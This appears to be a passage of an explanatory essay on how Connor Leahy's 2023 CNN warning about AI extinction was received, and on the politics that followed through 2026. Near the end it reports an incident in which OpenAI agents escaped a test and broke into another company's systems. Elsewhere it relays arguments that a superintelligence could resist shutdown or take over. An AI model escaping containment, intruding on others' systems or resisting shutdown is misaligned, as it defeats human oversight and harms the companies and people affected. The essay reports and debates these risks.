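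Margaret Mitchell's complaint that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech became a common objection to warnings like Leahy's. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

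The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

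Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings, with p-values in brackets, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
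| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The lower three rows don't show the consistent falls that should appear if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. The only fall is in Study 2, where participants thought immediate harms would matter less. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3, although Study 3 had no British participants. In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

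Mowshowitz concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but that goes further than the evidence. The experiments measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines, on scales that let them rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes much the same point, that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

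Senators largely pushed the subject of extinction aside at their May 2023 hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. The senators asked mostly about elections, privacy, copyright and liability, and towards the end Altman himself reminded them to make time for the risks of more capable systems. This was only one hearing, but it doesn't look much like the distraction that critics feared.

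### What became of the requests

That hearing also came closest to the testimony Leahy had asked for. On 4 May, two days after the broadcast, Altman and the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic and Microsoft met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under oath, as all its witnesses do. Blumenthal told him that the senators had invited him because he had been constructive in calling attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. The invitation may have had nothing to do with Leahy's appeal.

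Altman responded to the extinction quotation by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He gave no probability and did not mention extinction. Although he was under oath, his testimony was not the plain account of the risk that Leahy wanted.

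In his testimony, Altman suggested licences and safety tests for models above a certain level of capability, and agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to take a licence away. When Amanpour played a clip of this testimony in July, Leahy praised Altman for being unusually clear but advised viewers to "watch the hands, not the mouth". He asked why Altman kept building AI if he was so concerned about it.

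Altman's later positions make that advice look sensible, because he no longer wants the licensing he once offered. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to a comment by Peter Wildeford quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later he urged Congress to pay for testing by the Commerce Department and again urged it to reject approvals before release. He has not turned against all regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive company in bipartisan Senate talks on AI in September 2026.

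In August 2026, after a series of AI security incidents, House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, that the heads of the largest AI companies "should answer questions under oath". Leahy had requested almost exactly this three years earlier. The Democrats needed Johnson's help because, as Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) explains, they were in the minority and could not call a hearing or compel anyone to appear.

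The pause never had much chance, and Leahy's longer version had even less support. When Senator Josh Hawley raised the pause at the 2023 hearing, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. He still rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred standards that a model would have to meet. Even Marcus, who had signed the open letter, now cared more about keeping products from hundreds of millions of users until someone had checked them. Senator Cory Booker said "there will be no pause".

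Governments have not created anything like the joint control of AGI research that Leahy welcomed on air. Marcus suggested a milder version to the senators, a neutral international body like CERN that would work on AI safety without requiring companies to stop. In late 2026 international oversight still consists largely of promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below certain thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments about how to govern it. Neither can stop a company from training a model.

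## How the interview was received and what followed

There is very little evidence of how people received the interview at the time. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who has published a long roundup of AI news nearly every week since early 2023 and shares most of Leahy's fears, gave it only a sentence. In his issue of 4 May 2023, he linked to a three-minute clip and told readers that Leahy had gone on CNN to explain that he "does not expect any of this to end well". He offered no opinion on how well Leahy had done. He wrote slightly more about Schaake, who had criticised the United States for its lack of regulation but had also told Amanpour that worried Democrats and Republicans were forming a coalition she had "never seen before". He devoted a whole section to Hinton.

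There are no known viewing figures for the broadcast or surveys of its viewers. The programme's makers must have thought Leahy a good guest, because they had him back in July. The PBS transcript shows that they opened that edition with a clip in which Amanpour asks whether people are playing with fire and Leahy answers, "Absolutely. Without a doubt." In WNYC Studios' *I, Robot*, the radio host Brooke Gladstone later traced that spring's warnings through Steve Wozniak, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. She used the same Wozniak remark that Amanpour had played between Schaake's answers.

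### How to put the danger in one sentence

In the issue of 4 May, Mowshowitz defended "god-like AI" as a phrase for explaining the risk to the public, though he did not connect this with the interview. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had objected to the phrase. Mowshowitz thought "AGI" had become too ambiguous, whereas "god-like" made it clear that the AI would be so far ahead that people would lose. One of his readers replied that many people associate "God" with benevolence and love, and suggested "mastermind" instead. During the interview, Amanpour had to ask what "god-like AI" meant.

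A week later Mowshowitz wrote about a conversation between Elon Musk and the comedian Bill Maher, who had asked why machines much smarter than people wouldn't become their overlords. Mowshowitz thought this was probably "the best single point to make to most people", because it was both simple and the core of the problem. He based this on his experience that many people understood it at once.

Leahy had made nearly the same argument on CNN. He told Amanpour that if people created a system "vastly more intelligent than the human race", he didn't expect it to end well, according to PBS. But he didn't say how greater intelligence would lead to a bad ending, whereas Maher said the machines would take charge and left it to a sceptic to explain why they wouldn't. Hinton had explained the link that week in a 40-second CNN clip, saying there were few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling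 a more intelligent one. Leahy did the same in July by comparing humans and chimpanzees.

The obvious weakness in Maher's question is that clever people don't always rule over others. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar point on Twitter, telling Hinton that people less intelligent than him already manipulated him every day and he was still OK. Mowshowitz replied that if manipulating people was so easy, that was a reason to worry more. He was right, but Maher's question is only a reason to think humans would lose control, and it takes a further argument to show that they would go extinct.

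Mowshowitz was as wary as Leahy of making that argument through a story. He found it useful to discuss particular disasters with one person at a time, but very frustrating with a large audience, because people tended to assume the scenario he described was the only one they had to worry about.

### The other warnings that spring

Yudkowsky had given a mass audience a similar warning before Leahy did. On 29 March he wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. People laughed at the White House briefing on 30 March when a Fox News reporter asked about the article.

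The mood there had changed by 4 May, when President Biden dropped in on the meeting with the heads of AI companies and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Nothing suggests that Leahy's interview two days earlier contributed to the change.

Hinton appeared on Amanpour's programme on 9 May, though her colleague Hari Sreenivasan interviewed him. The transcript, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), shows that he spent longer than Leahy on why machines might overtake people. He said a Google chatbot had explained why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of whether such systems understood anything. He also said ChatGPT knew thousands of times more than any person, though its network had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. He took this as a strong sign that the machine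 had a better way of learning.

Hinton was much less sure than Leahy about how things would turn out. He thought it possible that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", but said it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He said predicting the future was like looking into fog, and he couldn't see beyond about five years. Like Leahy, he did not describe how an AI would take over.

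Leahy and Hinton also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. Leahy hoped governments would take control of AGI research, while Hinton thought the companies' own researchers would have to learn how to keep control of the systems by running many small experiments as they built them. Hinton wanted spending on safety to be comparable to spending on development, but estimated that 99% of the money went into developing AI and 1% into its dangers. He expected countries to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because none of them would want it to happen, just as the Cold War powers had cooperated to prevent nuclear war. He still thought a pause was unrealistic, but conceded that asking for one might have been a sensible way to get media attention.

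On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the CAIS statement, whose signatories wanted reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CNN reported the statement the same day, and its media reporter Oliver Darcy asked whether people were taking such warnings seriously enough. Leahy had warned of the same risk four weeks earlier, and Amanpour had called his answer "very dystopian". The statement included no estimate of how likely extinction was and no proposals for what to do about it, which made it easy for people who disagreed about a pause to sign together.

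The interview brought the subject of extinction to Amanpour's viewers early, when, as the writer Stuart Ritchie complained, much of the coverage of Hinton's resignation was about misinformation and lost jobs and never mentioned existential risk. It would be hard to credit the interview with any effect beyond that.

### Did the public listen?

Some people who worried about extinction thought that speaking frankly was already working. On 11 May, Mowshowitz quoted a safety advocate who argued that the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article had greatly widened what people were willing to discuss. The advocate had once advised against such frankness, and he thought that everyone who had done so should admit they had been wrong.

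Polls from that year are consistent with this, but they can't show that the warnings were responsible. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults between 9 and 15 May 2023, and 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But ChatGPT had only just come out when Pew did the earlier survey, so people had many new reasons to be concerned by August, and Pew did not ask about extinction.

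In June 2025 Pew's figure was 50%, so public concern had changed little since 2023. The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question that autumn and found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its poll warrants some caution.

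The institute published the poll in October 2025 with a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories were a strange mixture. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names three in its title, and another was Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters. Trump's own officials were unmoved. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

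### Leahy's campaign for a ban

Leahy had by then moved from research towards politics. In 2023 he told Amanpour that alignment was a scientific and engineering problem, and to a large degree a political one. In July 2026 he told the journalist Robert Wright that the problem was "political not technical".

Leahy explained why he shut down Conjecture in Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German-language interview. He thought that learning to control a superintelligence might take the world's best scientists 50 years, and that hardly anyone was funding the work. He said Conjecture had done some good research but there wasn't enough money for it, and that customers had only ever wanted to know how many workers they could fire if they bought the product.

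He then joined ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, who had worked for him at Conjecture. The ControlAI web page *Connor Leahy* lists him as US executive director and says he has briefed governments on extinction risk in countries including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. ControlAI wants a law against developing superintelligence, which goes well beyond the longer pause that Leahy wanted in 2023. It says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected representatives in support of such a law.

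His explanation of the danger has changed less. He still begins with the fact that nobody writes an AI line by line. But he told his German interviewer much more than he had told Amanpour about what might happen next. He said there could be millions or billions of copies of a superintelligence, with little use for people who take up space, food and energy. He compared switching it off to shutting down Google, which has no single plug and has lawyers and security guards to stop anyone who tries. He also warned that the world might pass the point of no return within 18 months. That deadline makes the warning more urgent, but he will lose credibility if it passes and people are still obviously in control.

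ControlAI does much of its work in private. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), its British staff write to members of Parliament who have never heard of them, brief them one at a time about extinction risk, and ask them to support binding regulation in public. By 5 May 2026, the organisation reported 125 signatories from several parties to a statement describing superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The signatories asked for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a ban.

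In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he and Leahy both testified. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Those numbers don't measure how many people the argument persuaded. There was some movement towards legislation that month, when British MPs from several parties proposed letting a minister order data centres to shut down in a catastrophic emergency.

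US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Hinton had said on Amanpour's programme in May 2023 that he talked to Sanders the week before, though about making it a crime to pass off AI-generated videos as real.

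### Amanpour's programme in 2026

In 2026, several guests interviewed by Amanpour's colleagues on her programme argued against the kind of warning Leahy had given there. In May the journalist Josh Tyrangiel said that AI companies' talk of either curing cancer or dooming humanity made people "tune out". In PBS's *AI for Good* (2026) he preferred to talk about the Cleveland Clinic, where software now alerts doctors to possible sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Sepsis deaths there fell by 41% in a year, although the hospital had also made its staff more aware of the condition. Tyrangiel offered no evidence that people were tuning out, and Pew's figures don't suggest it, though people who tell a pollster they are worried may still not want to hear more about it.

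The next month Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accused AI companies of "doom trolling", which means telling customers that the companies' own products might cause a catastrophe. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) he suggested that such talk made the companies look important, helped them recruit engineers, and might bring in regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. He said it also made people miserable, and that some of them had written to tell him so.

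Newport's main example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company presented as too dangerous for general release and then released about six weeks later with extra safeguards. He thought it was not much better at hacking than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest otherwise. In April 2026, a preview version became the first model to take over the institute's small simulated company network.

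He was more convincing when he said that a company should not announce a superweapon and then sell it. But he thought the main reason for the warnings was that people in Silicon Valley talk this way and have come to find it normal. If so, many of them probably mean it. It is also hard to accuse Leahy of serving the companies now, since he wants to outlaw what they are trying to build, though the accusation was easier to make in 2023, when he was running an AI company.

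On 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill, the programme discussed a serious security incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Sreenivasan read out a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the incident and felt that it was more than halfway to "full-blown A.I. takeover". His guest, Heidy Khlaaf, completely disagreed. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the transcript of CNN's *Amanpour* (2026), she says that OpenAI had trained the agents to attack computer systems, put them in an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. She adds that a nuclear reactor can also run out of control, and nobody concludes from this that it is superintelligent.

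Khlaaf's objection is close to the one Schaake made in 2023, that people build these systems and should answer for them. It doesn't refute Leahy's argument, because a system that its makers fail to control can be dangerous whether or not it has intentions. Khlaaf also wanted some of the same things as Leahy. He had complained to Amanpour that AI companies faced no audits, and three years later Khlaaf called for compulsory ones, because OpenAI could still choose its own auditor and decide what to show it.
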